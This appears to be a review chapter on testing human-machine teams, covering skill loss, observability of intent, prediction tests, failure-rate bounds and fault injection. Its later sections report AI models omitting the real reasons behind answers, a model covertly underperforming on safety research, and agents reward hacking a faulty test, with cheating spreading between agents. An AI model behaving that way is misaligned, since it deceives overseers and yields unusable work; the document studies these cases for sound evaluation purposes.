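An average is the wrong basis for the decision if the remaining 1% contains the worst hours. An attacker who disables a network may also disable the mapping tool, so the cyber protection team would lose its machine when it most needed to work well, and would perform at 50 instead of 80. The objection holds only if the machine's failures are rare, do not coincide with emergencies, and do little harm while people work at their reduced level, or if people can regain the skill before they need it.

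If people's skills have weakened, the machine must also be reliable on unfamiliar cases, or something else must catch its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's recommendation that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it malfunctioned. A more reliable machine makes a loss of skill less dangerous but doesn't prevent it. Wu and colleagues' simulated assistant was never wrong, and Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the solutions in advance.

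Finally, people must not still need the lost skill while the machine is working. For example, a doctor has to bring a growth into the camera's view before an AI system can mark it. If exposure to AI did cause the fall in the detection rate in Poland, having AI always available would not have made up for it, because the rate with AI on was still about three percentage points below the original.

Organisations can check whether these conditions hold. MIT suggests that employers audit their staff with tests or planted errors to see whether they still catch the machine's mistakes. For outages, the sponsor should state how long the machine might be unavailable and how well people must perform without it. The evaluator can then switch the machine off for that long, test people on both routine and difficult cases, and repeat the test as the workforce changes.

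## Whether people and machines can see each other's intentions

Mutual observability of intent is the degree to which people and machines can each tell what the other is trying to do and will do next. A machine's "intent" here means only the goal its actions currently serve, and does not imply that it has a mind. Observability matters because an expert who can take over from a machine still has to notice when to do so. Suppose a cyber protection team's AI agent switches from mapping the network to isolating servers that an intruder may have reached. A colleague who thinks it is still mapping may reconnect one of those servers. Similarly, if the colleague changes the plan, the agent may carry on with the old one.

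### Data, explanations and trust

A machine can show users its data without showing what it intends to do. For example, the mapping tool could pass its transparency check even if users cannot tell which part of the network it will scan next.

Explanations after the fact come too late for coordination. If an agent isolates a server because of odd traffic, a report explaining why is useful at the next day's review, but a colleague needs to know before reconnecting the server.

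Trust is a willingness to rely on something, and it can be high even when observability is low. Most airline passengers trust the autopilot without any idea of what it will do next. An operator who knows that a tool always skips printers can predict its behavior well and distrust it for that reason. A survey of trust therefore cannot replace a test of whether people can predict what the machine will do.

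While work goes to plan, each party can use the plan to predict what the other will do. Observability matters most when someone departs from the plan, because a party that misses the change will adapt to a situation that no longer exists. The drone crews faced this problem in autonomy failures, when the pilot flew off before the photographer had finished.

### From team players to coactive design

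*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) asked designers to let users see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and to let users redirect them. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) extended the requirement to both people and machines, starting from how people coordinate with each other. People who work together make a usually unspoken agreement, the "Basic Compact", to pursue shared goals and to signal if they intend to drop out.

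They also maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. During an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander called a staff member to make sure that person had seen it. Both had access to the same data, but the commander could not tell from the display whether the staff member had noticed the event.

Three of the ten challenges concern intent. A machine should be reasonably predictable and able to predict others. It should also make its goals, changes and upcoming actions obvious and be able to interpret people's signals. Klein and colleagues give the example of ice on an aircraft's wing, where the automation corrects for the uneven lift without showing the crew that it is doing so. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears its limits, and then take over too late or unprepared.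 Until then, any score of how well the aircraft holds its course would look normal.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, condensed these ideas into three properties that designers can work with:

- Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible, and can interpret what the other makes visible.
- Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on a party's actions when they plan their own.
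- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Mutual observability of intent combines parts of the first two properties, and directability lets people act on what they have seen. The designer aims to provide enough of each property for the job. Too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### Turning interdependence into requirements

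Johnson and colleagues propose interdependence analysis for deciding how much people and machines need to see of each other's intentions. The designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that each requires. The designer then considers different ways to divide the roles and gives each party a colour for each requirement.

| Colour | Party doing the subtask | Party in support |
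|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Their simplest example is a robot that can steer around obstacles but cannot always tell whether an obstacle is passable. The robot is rated yellow for that judgment, and so is a human operator in a supporting role. If the designer uses the operator's help, the operator must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the robot must predictably ask before it proceeds (predictability), and the operator's answer must change what the robot does (directability). The robot's developer met all three requirements with a handheld device that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. An evaluator could test predictability by placing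 20 doubtful obstacles in the robot's path and counting how often it asks.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. For one subtask, picking up a hose, the team first automated the grasp as a fixed script. It often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then added a preview of each step, and later let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose runs that counted, the operator used 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

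The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is weak evidence for the method, because the contestants also differed in their software, their operators and many other ways. The history of the grasping script is more informative, because the team kept the task the same and mainly changed what the operator could see and do.

### Pausing the work to ask for predictions

The most direct test is to stop the work, hide the displays and ask each party what the other will do next. When the work resumes, the evaluator compares the answers with what happens. Human factors researchers already use such pauses in the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to ask about the current situation.

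In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) came close to running a full prediction test. Sixty people each flew a simulated aircraft and searched for targets alongside a second aircraft controlled by a rule-based AI agent. One group first read a six-page description of the agent, another had a practice round with it, and a control group did neither. The researchers paused the game every minute, but asked only where the two aircraft were and how much health they had left. After the last round, they gave participants a quiz on what the agent would do in three situations.

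On average, the readers scored 1.85 out of 3, those who had practised scored 1.84 and the control group scored 1.50. The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Bowers and colleagues reproduce one of the three questions, which had two possible answers. If the other two also had two, guessing would score 1.5 on average, the same as the control group scored after four rounds with the agent.

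The hardest question was whether the agent would favour a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. It would not, because its rule required a lead of at least seven. In each group, between 30% and 47% of participants answered correctly. Someone who understands the agent well enough to work with it could easily miss such a fine distinction, so an evaluator should choose questions whose answers would change what the person does.

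Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, asked about intentions during the work, but they studied pairs of people rather than people working with machines. In each of 25 pairs, one person guided the other in drawing a route on a map. The researchers stopped them when the route was 25%, 50% and 75% complete and asked each about the partner's intention since the last stop. A stop usually took only 10 to 20 seconds, which suggests that the method is quick enough for wider use. The questions covered only past intentions, so the answers could not be tested as predictions of the partner's next move.

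The timing of a pause also matters, because an evaluator who pauses at random will often ask questions that people can answer without understanding the other party's intent. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) defines a critical decision point as a state in which different goals call for different next actions. For example, an observer can predict that a cook mixing batter will keep stirring without knowing whether the cook is making pancakes or muffins. The goal becomes clear when the cook chooses a frying pan or a muffin tin.

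Evaluators should define anticipation before they see the results, because the definition can change the findings. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), language models played a human and a robot and predicted each other's next actions. A stricter definition of anticipation lowered their accuracy at predicting the type of action by 16 percentage points, more than a third of the original figure. It also changed which role appeared to predict better.

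### Correcting for chance

A high prediction score may only mean that the machine usually does the same thing. Suppose an evaluator pauses the work 100 times to ask an operator whether the machine will take its default action or an alternative, and the operator is right 80 times.

| | Machine took the default | Machine took the alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator predicted the default | 65 | 10 | 75 |
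| Operator predicted the alternative | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Both the machine's choices and the operator's predictions are "default" 75% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree with a probability of

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the operator achieved:

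κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than chance. Someone who predicted "default" every time would be right 75% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The operator foresaw only 15 of the machine's 25 departures from the default, which is the most important figure in the table for adaptation. An evaluator should report this figure separately, because kappa gives the same weight to a missed departure as to a false alarm.

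The precision of kappa depends on the number of pauses. If the 100 predictions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. With only 20 pauses and the same proportions, it would run from about 0 to 0.93, which is too wide to reliably distinguish an operator who understands the machine from one who is guessing.

Chen and colleagues had language models predict the type of action that each person in the map task would take next. Every model scored 100% for the guides, because guides could only send messages. Kappa is undefined for the guides because chance agreement is also 100%. For the partners, who could draw and erase as well as send messages, GPT-5.5 was right 56% to 59% of the time.

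### Information volunteered and information requested

People who can see what a colleague is trying to do often supply information before the colleague asks for it. The anticipation ratio measures this as the number of items of information volunteered divided by the number requested. If two teams each exchange information 40 times, a team with 30 volunteered items and 10 requests has a ratio of 3, while a team with 10 volunteered items and 30 requests has a ratio of 1/3.

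Recent studies of human-AI teams mostly report message counts, and their results conflict. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), however, human-AI teams communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams. The tasks differed greatly, which may explain the conflict. Neither result shows who anticipated whose needs, because message counts do not distinguish help from questions.

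In the control task, the AI agent communicated more than its human teammates. A single ratio for such a team could look good because the agent sends a lot of unrequested information, even if its teammates tell it nothing. The evaluator should therefore calculate one ratio for communication from the agent to its teammates and another for communication from them to the agent.

A machine can still inflate the score by sending updates that its operator doesn't need. If it sends 200 updates and the operator makes 8 requests, the ratio of updates to requests is 25. But if the operator needed only 12 of those updates, the operator had 20 needs in all, and the machine met 60% of them without being asked. That percentage is a better measure, though someone has to judge which updates the operator needed. It also avoids dividing by zero when the operator makes no requests. An absence of requests can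 be a bad sign, because people do not ask about a change they have not noticed.

### The delay before anyone notices a change of goal

To measure how long a change of goal goes unnoticed, the evaluator needs to know when it occurred. The evaluator can cause the change, for example by secretly giving one party a new destination, and then record when the other party first names the new goal or acts on it. Grimm and colleagues' relaxation times for autonomy failures are a similar measure, but they time the whole crew's activity, not the moment when someone recognised what the pilot was doing.

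Recognising a person's goal for the first time is easier than detecting that it has changed. Ghose and colleagues built a robot that steers the interaction towards points where a person's next move reveals their goal. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the other methods tested. However, its calculations assume that people never switch goals during a task.

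A machine can recognise a person's first goal quickly and still be slow to notice when that goal changes. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) describes a rule that makes this difference easy to calculate. In its game, a person walks to one of several work stations, and an AI "fetcher" has to infer which one and bring the right tool. Whenever the person moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. It commits to a station once the probability exceeds 0.95.

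If there are only two stations, A and B, in opposite directions, the person's first step towards A raises the probability that A is their goal from 50% to 95.2%, so the fetcher commits to A immediately. If the person takes five steps towards A and then turns round, each step towards B cancels one of the earlier steps. The fetcher is still committed to A after four steps back, the odds are even after five, and it commits to B on the sixth. The delay grows with the time the person spent on the old goal.

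A designer could shorten the delay by never letting a probability fall below 5%. The fetcher would then commit to B on the second step. It would also react more readily to a person who was only walking around an obstacle, so an evaluator should report false alarms together with the delay.

### The machine's view of people

Most studies test whether people understand the machine, and few test the reverse. Guidance for testers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US Department of Defense, states that anyone who assesses the human's cognition needs to assess the machine's too. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), which contains this guidance, includes knowledge of teammates in its list of machine measures.

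Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, show how such a test can work. They paused a cooking game every 30 seconds to ask people two questions about the state of the kitchen, then compared the answers with predictions from a robot's model of each person. The two agreed moderately well. Kolb and Feigh did not ask about people's plans, but the same procedure would suit questions about intent. Using it outside a game would require new data because, according to *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), nobody has yet collected people's answers to such questions in a representative home or workplace.

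Attempts to predict what people will do have had mixed results. A program in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) predicted a person's next action as accurately as humans did, but the people were acting out simple scripts, which are more regular than most work.

Chen and colleagues also had language models predict how each person in the map task would describe the partner's intent, using five options such as "understood and aligned". Claude 4.6 Sonnet was right 71% to 76% of the time for the people who drew the route, but only 45% to 51% for their guides. Its four scores average about 61%. In the test sessions, people chose "understood and aligned" for about 65% of actions on average, so a program that always gave that answer would have done roughly as well. This comparison is approximate because the number of actions varied between sessions and roles, but it is a good reason to report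 kappa for the machine's predictions as well as the operator's.

### The cost of showing more

Every signal takes time to send and attention to read. Klein and colleagues list controlling these demands among their ten challenges and warn that an alarm with a fixed threshold will usually sound too early or too late. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) reports that two-way communication has sometimes lowered performance and increased people's reported workload.

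Amitai and colleagues tested a display of the stations the fetcher still considered possible with 279 people. Some could always see the display, some could see it by pressing a button, and the rest never saw it. The groups did not differ significantly in steps taken, speed, satisfaction or workload. The improved "collaboration perception" in the paper's title comes from open-ended answers, in which people who had the display described more deliberate attempts to guide the fetcher.

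This experiment therefore found no clear benefit or drawback to displaying intent. The fetcher's movements already gave people some idea of what it had inferred, and nobody's goal changed without warning. A display of intent should be most useful when goals do change this way, so testing it only in routine conditions is likely to underestimate its value.

### Predictability against adaptivity

A machine that adapts may become harder to predict. Klein and colleagues point out that the more a system adjusts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust in return. A measure that rewards designers for predictability alone would favour rigid machines, because a machine that always takes the default action is perfectly predictable, even when the default has become dangerous.

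The conflict is less severe if people can predict when the machine will depart from its routine, even if they cannot predict exactly what it will do. Klein and colleagues give the example of a driver who switches on the emergency blinkers while rushing someone to hospital. Other drivers still do not know which lane the car will take, but they know that it may break the usual rules. Designers can also set firm limits on what a machine may do without approval and leave it some freedom within them. An evaluator should therefore test people's predictions in situations that require adaptation, and record both whether the machine adapted when it should have and whether it gave enough warning.

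### Stated reasons and real ones

Many AI systems can now describe their plans and reasons in plain language, but these descriptions help people see a system's intent only if they reflect what determines its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer apply, but the experiment shows that a plausible account can leave out the deciding factor.

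The omission can matter in real work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research.

Prediction tests offer some protection against misleading statements of a machine's plans because they score people's predictions against what the machine does. If operators rely on a misleading statement, their predictions will often be wrong and kappa will fall. The test can reveal this only in the situations it includes, so an evaluator should vary the stated purpose of a task while keeping the work the same, and check whether the machine's behaviour still matches its stated plan.

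## Testing before a failure occurs

Buyers and regulators want to know how a work system will cope with trouble before it occurs, but this is hard to find out for four reasons. A clean test record is weak evidence about rare failures, and it applies only to conditions like those tested. Events that people have rehearsed no longer surprise them. The system may also have changed by the time the study is finished.

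### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a cyber protection team gets through *n* independent practice attacks without a failure. If the true chance of failing each time is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a team that faced ten attacks a day would fail about once every ten days. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean trials.

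The 1% figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate, so the real rate may be far lower. An evaluator who knows a similar system well may have good reason to think it is, but the 300 trials alone cannot show this.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 crews each complete ten scenarios, and a crew that copes with one scenario copes with them all, the 300 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound is about 10%.

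Running more trials of the same kind does not show how a team would handle conditions that the test left out. If 2% of real attacks are unlike anything in the practice set, the team might fail against all of them even after succeeding in a million practice trials. The evaluator could instead draw trials at random from real work, which would include unusual conditions in proportion to how often they occur. But a condition that occurs in one attack in a thousand has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300 attacks.

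Sampling is even less reassuring when someone is looking for what it missed. In *Toward Metrics for Cyber Resilience*, Ford, Carvalho and colleagues imagine a site whose owner repairs nine of its ten vulnerable web servers. An attacker who finds the tenth still gets in, even though the risk seems to have fallen by 90%.

### Surprises that someone has planned

*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out a paradox in training for resilience. Nobody can train for an unknown event, and if pilots had trained for it, their response would show training rather than resilience. Tests have the same problem because the evaluator has to specify the surprise in advance.

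The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because an event that an evaluator spent months preparing can still surprise a crew that meets it for the first time. It can surprise each crew only once, and only if earlier crews have not told it what to expect. People in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, as Grimm and colleagues' drone crews must have done after a few missions. No evaluator can stage an event that nobody has imagined, so tests with events that are new to the crew provide only indirect evidence about how a crew would handle events that are new to everyone.

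Even a familiar event can surprise people if it comes in an unfamiliar way. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). Eighteen airline pilots faced three emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator: a stall (in which the wings lose lift), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each emergency came both in the form pilots know from training and in a less familiar form.

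All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions but often made errors in the others, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* reports that the pilots' responses to surprising events were slower and varied more from one pilot to the next.

An evaluator who tested only the familiar versions would have recorded no failures. With 18 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for each event is about 15%, and it applies only to events presented as they are in training. The pilots' training records suggested that stalls and engine failures were well inside their competence envelope, but the envelope was narrower than that. The experiment was small and does not separate the effect of startle from that of unfamiliar cues. It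 may also understate the problem, because the pilots knew they were in a simulator.

*Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events* (Pruchnicki, Key and Rao, 2019), a review for the FAA, describes an experiment in which one group of pilots practised manoeuvres in unpredictable and varied ways, while another practised the same manoeuvres in a predictable way. The first group understood and handled a subsequent surprise better. A planned surprise can therefore reveal a real difference between two groups, even though it cannot represent every surprise.

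Neither review found an accepted way to measure resilience. Pruchnicki and colleagues drew on about 400 texts and concluded that the problem was "largely left unresolved", because earlier attempts lacked a sound measurement method. They mentioned Hoffman and Hancock's response-time measure only as a suggestion. Three years later, Hancock and colleagues still found no standard measure and cited a warning that people who are resilient in one situation may not be in another. They did not call the problem solved, even though Hancock had helped devise the response-time measure.

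### Work that changes before the study ends

The work changes before a thorough series of experiments can end, a problem Hoffman and colleagues call the "fundamental disconnect." Users' experience and motivation, the difficulty of the cases, the make-up of the team and the layout of the screen can all affect the result. Ten such factors with two levels each have 1,024 combinations. Some statistical designs test only a small fraction of these, but they assume that most of the factors do not interact, and in human-machine work the factors often do interact.

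Hoffman and colleagues propose the Designer's Gamble, the bet that a tool's benefits will show even in a realistic test. They question why a test should control factors that nobody will control in the real work. They would also hold designers to the bet. A developer who declines it must promise less, so the sponsor benefits whether or not the developer accepts.

The argument for realistic variation is sound, but more variation means a study needs more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, it needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. For example, a new mapping tool might help people find five more devices on average. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10 in the laboratory, *d* is 0.5 and each group needs 64 people. If the standard deviation is 20 in real work, *d* falls to 0.25 and each group needs 256. A realistic test with only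 64 people per group would have about a 30% chance of detecting the improvement.

Losing the gamble therefore does not show that a tool is useless, but winning it is stronger evidence that the tool helps, if the comparison is fair. If the keenest staff volunteer for the new tool, their enthusiasm may account for the gain. The evaluator can prevent this by assigning people at random and leaving everything else as it is in normal work. This takes little effort and keeps all the variation that Hoffman and colleagues want to preserve.

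The gamble is unlikely to reveal rare failures. A failure that happens on average once a year has about a 4% chance of occurring in a two-week trial, so a tool with a disastrous flaw could easily beat the old method. There may also be no old method to compare with, as Hoffman and colleagues concede about new forms of cyber defence. And in a hospital, a failure during the trial would harm patients rather than the designers. A safety-critical tool should therefore be tested where a failure harms nobody before it is given a realistic trial.

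### Scenarios with built-in complications

One such test is a simulated scenario that begins as ordinary work and then introduces a complication that makes the usual response inadequate. The complications below would suit a cyber protection team.

| Complication | What happens in the exercise | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading information | The map still shows a server that its owner removed last week | Time until someone doubts the map |
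| Missing resource | Nobody can reach the one person with the administrator's password | Whether the team finds another way in |
| Conflicting goals | Isolating an infected server would shut down a hospital laboratory | Who decides, and how long the decision takes |
| Second event | Another intrusion begins while the team is repairing the first | Which work the team postpones or drops |

The complication should come at a point where a good response differs from the practised routine. Otherwise a team could pass without noticing the complication. The evaluator should also write down beforehand what counts as failure, and run the same scenario without the complication for comparison. Casner, Geven and Williams did something similar when they paired familiar and unfamiliar versions of one event. Pruchnicki and colleagues report that Casner's team also recommended switching off automation in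 training, so that pilots learn to recognise an event unaided. Switching it off in a test would show whether they can do so.

The evaluator can hide sessions with complications among ordinary ones so that people don't expect trouble, but this takes many sessions. If one session in ten contains a complication, 60 complicated trials require 600 sessions, and even if none of the 60 ends in failure, the true failure rate could still be 5%. Each complication also needs several versions of similar difficulty, because a team that has met one will recognise it again.

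Because of these costs, scenarios are better for finding weaknesses than for proving that none exist. For example, if one team trusts an outdated map for an hour, that is enough reason to examine the map more closely.

### Deliberate faults in running software

Software engineers can test far more often by causing faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down some of the company's servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Fault injection in a live service is often called chaos engineering.

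In a careful test, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of orders customers complete each minute, and predict how a particular fault will affect it. They inject the fault into a small part of the service and compare that part with the rest. If the measure drops below a limit they set beforehand, they stop the test and restore the service. Otherwise, they can repeat the test on a larger part.

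Automation makes large samples practical. If engineers cause one server failure a day for a year and service is never interrupted, the chance that such a failure will interrupt it has an upper bound of about 0.8%. This bound applies only to the kind of failure tested. In the earlier control-room example, the backup link did not respond when old readings were repeated. The engineers could have found this flaw by injecting stale data as well as stopping the data entirely. Delayed messages, wrong values and partial failures are often harder to detect than a complete stop, so a good set of injected faults should include them.

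A fault that the software repairs by itself tests only the software. To test the work system, the engineers have to choose a fault that people must fix, then record how long the staff take to notice it, find the cause and restore service. They also have to keep the date secret from the staff on duty, or the result will show how well they prepare for a drill. Nobody should test an infusion pump this way while it is attached to a patient, but a ward could run the same test with a spare pump and a mannequin.

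### Varying the case and the machine's answer together

Injected faults are usually breakdowns, but an AI tool can also give its user a wrong answer while working exactly as built. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods's laboratory at Ohio State began a research programme called Joint Activity Testing in 2020, aimed especially at medicine and defence, according to the university. Its tests put people and machine through cases of varying difficulty, including some that the machine handles well, some moderately well and some badly.

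In 2025 Morey and colleagues published one of these tests in *npj Digital Medicine*, and described it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked with four versions of an early-warning tool:

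- no AI help;
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- annotations that marked the relevant vital signs;
- both the percentage and the annotations.

Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

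A loss of more than 100% is possible because the score is a difference. If nurses without AI rate emergency patients three points higher than other patients on average, an improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A loss of 110% would change it to −0.3, meaning the nurses would be slightly more worried about the patients in less danger.

An overall average could hide this completely. If a hospital's tool were highly accurate in 90% of cases and badly misleading in 10%, with the effects just given, the average change would be

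0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 110% = 43%

A buyer who saw only the 43% figure would have good reason to install the tool, but wouldn't know about the other cases. Under the same assumptions, the average would stay positive as long as the AI was right more than about 65% of the time.

The study is strong evidence that a wrong prediction can mislead people about cases they would have judged well alone. It is weaker evidence about experienced nurses, since only about a dozen took part. The participants also rated records instead of caring for patients, so they could not examine anyone or ask a colleague. On a real ward, nurses might correct a bad prediction by doing so, though noise and time pressure might make it harder to question.

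If a tool is right 95% of the time, 100 typical cases will contain only about five errors, too few to study. The evaluator can include more errors, report the results for right and wrong predictions separately, and then weight them by how often each occurs in practice. But people who see the tool fail in half the cases will soon stop believing it, so the test will underestimate how much they would trust it at work. Showing each person only a few errors and testing many people avoids most of this bias, but costs more.

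### Why testing the parts is not enough

The algorithm struggled with cases that nurses found easy without it, and its misleading predictions cancelled out the nurses' strength on those cases. A buyer who had seen only separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm could reasonably have expected each to cover for the other. The result fits what Wojton and colleagues tell military testers, that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since a team with a broken sensor will predictably miss things.

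Teams of AI agents provide a more extreme example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test no correct program could pass. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. The instructions prohibited this and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The agents working alone all ran one OpenAI model, and 7% of them cheated.

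Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An evaluator who had tested only a single agent would have approved a component that behaved quite differently in a team.

Adding a good reviewer did not fully solve the problem. In another of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer checked the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat stayed in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw one (about a third) went on to cheat. Testing the worker and reviewer separately would not have revealed this, because the worker would have seemed mostly honest and the reviewer almost perfect. The reviewer might well have caught the new cheats too, but those workers would still have produced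 nothing usable.

Many of these experiments used only one live agent and gave it a record that Vaid had prepared. A test of one part of a system can therefore reveal the problem if it includes what the rest of the system would supply, but that is hard to know in advance. When Vaid told lone agents in a single sentence that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any other agent do it. An evaluator has to run the whole system at least once to find out which messages, records and labels to include in tests of its parts.

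The size of the effect depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents without acceptance labels, cheating spread on one problem, but on another none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped much more before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". The teams contained only machines, so the experiments did not test how people would respond to the same record or whether a person in the team would stop the spread.

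*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents involving mixed teams. Automated systems sometimes hid each other's misbehaviour from the crew. Some compensated for another system's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Hidden connections could also make supposedly separate backups fail together. Investigators studied these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show that such interactions happen, but not how often.

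### What a passed test supports

A passed test supports only a narrow claim, which the evaluator should state in full, such as "No crew failed in 60 independent trials with these three complications, this version of the software and crews with this training. The failure rate in such trials is below 5%, at 95% confidence." A broader claim requires an argument that the real conditions resemble the test. That argument may be convincing, especially if the trials varied widely and the results hardly changed, but it is a separate judgement from the test result.

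Wojton and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that measuring a team's abilities and interactions, as well as its results, shows whether it is effective "in general" and not just on the task observed. Knowing how a team works helps predict what it will do elsewhere. If its members pass on bad news quickly in five different scenarios, they will probably do so in a sixth. But Wojton and colleagues' list of measures is a framework for choosing what to record, and it includes no test of such predictions.

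Ford and colleagues take the opposite view, that a general set of resilience metrics for computer systems is impractical. Their example is an electric generator whose voltage drops after a disturbance. One customer's equipment stops if the voltage ever falls below a minimum, while another customer can tolerate a deep drop but not a long one. A generator that fails completely for one second is useless to the first customer but fine for the second, while one whose voltage sags slightly for an hour may suit only the first. Which generator ranks as more resilient also depends on where the evaluator draws the system's boundary, because either one might satisfy both customers if the system includes a battery.

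They conclude that an evaluator can often say which of two systems did better in given circumstances, but not how much more resilient it is, and that no universal method can combine the results of different scenarios into one ranking. This conclusion is more convincing than the claim to general effectiveness, because it follows from customers' differing needs. Buyers can still make some comparisons. If one mapping tool helps teams recover at least as quickly as another in every scenario that matters to the buyer, and costs no more, the buyer does not need to weigh the scenarios against each other.

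Ford and colleagues also want researchers and sponsors to share standard scenarios, because an evaluator who chooses the scenario can strongly influence the result. Shared scenarios would make comparisons fairer and easier to repeat, but they would also become familiar, which can raise scores, as it did for the 747 pilots. A sensible compromise would be to publish how the scenarios are built, retire each one after use, and keep the next set secret.

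### Measurement in operation

A system in service faces real surprises, and its users supply variety that a test lacks. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluations centred on an AI model hide how its behaviour varies across users, workflows and settings. A test before deployment can sample at most a few of these.

Success in a test may also not carry over to work. Hancock and colleagues describe a course that taught 19 pilots a three-step technique for recovering from a startling event. The course appeared to improve how they handled surprises in training, but at follow-up only a small percentage had used the technique in an unexpected situation at work. Fellow crew members may not have known the technique, and it was not part of standard procedure, obstacles that could not have been detected from a simulator score.

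Woods also sees a need to keep measuring because he expects highly autonomous software to misbehave as people delegate more authority to it, with larger consequences as it becomes more capable. He warns that a machine can act correctly for the situation in its model when the real situation is different, a warning he traces to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. He also cites the outage at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025, which disrupted many seemingly unrelated services, and others at Azure and Cloudflare soon afterwards. He thinks the industry is heading for "safety and systems engineering malpractice".

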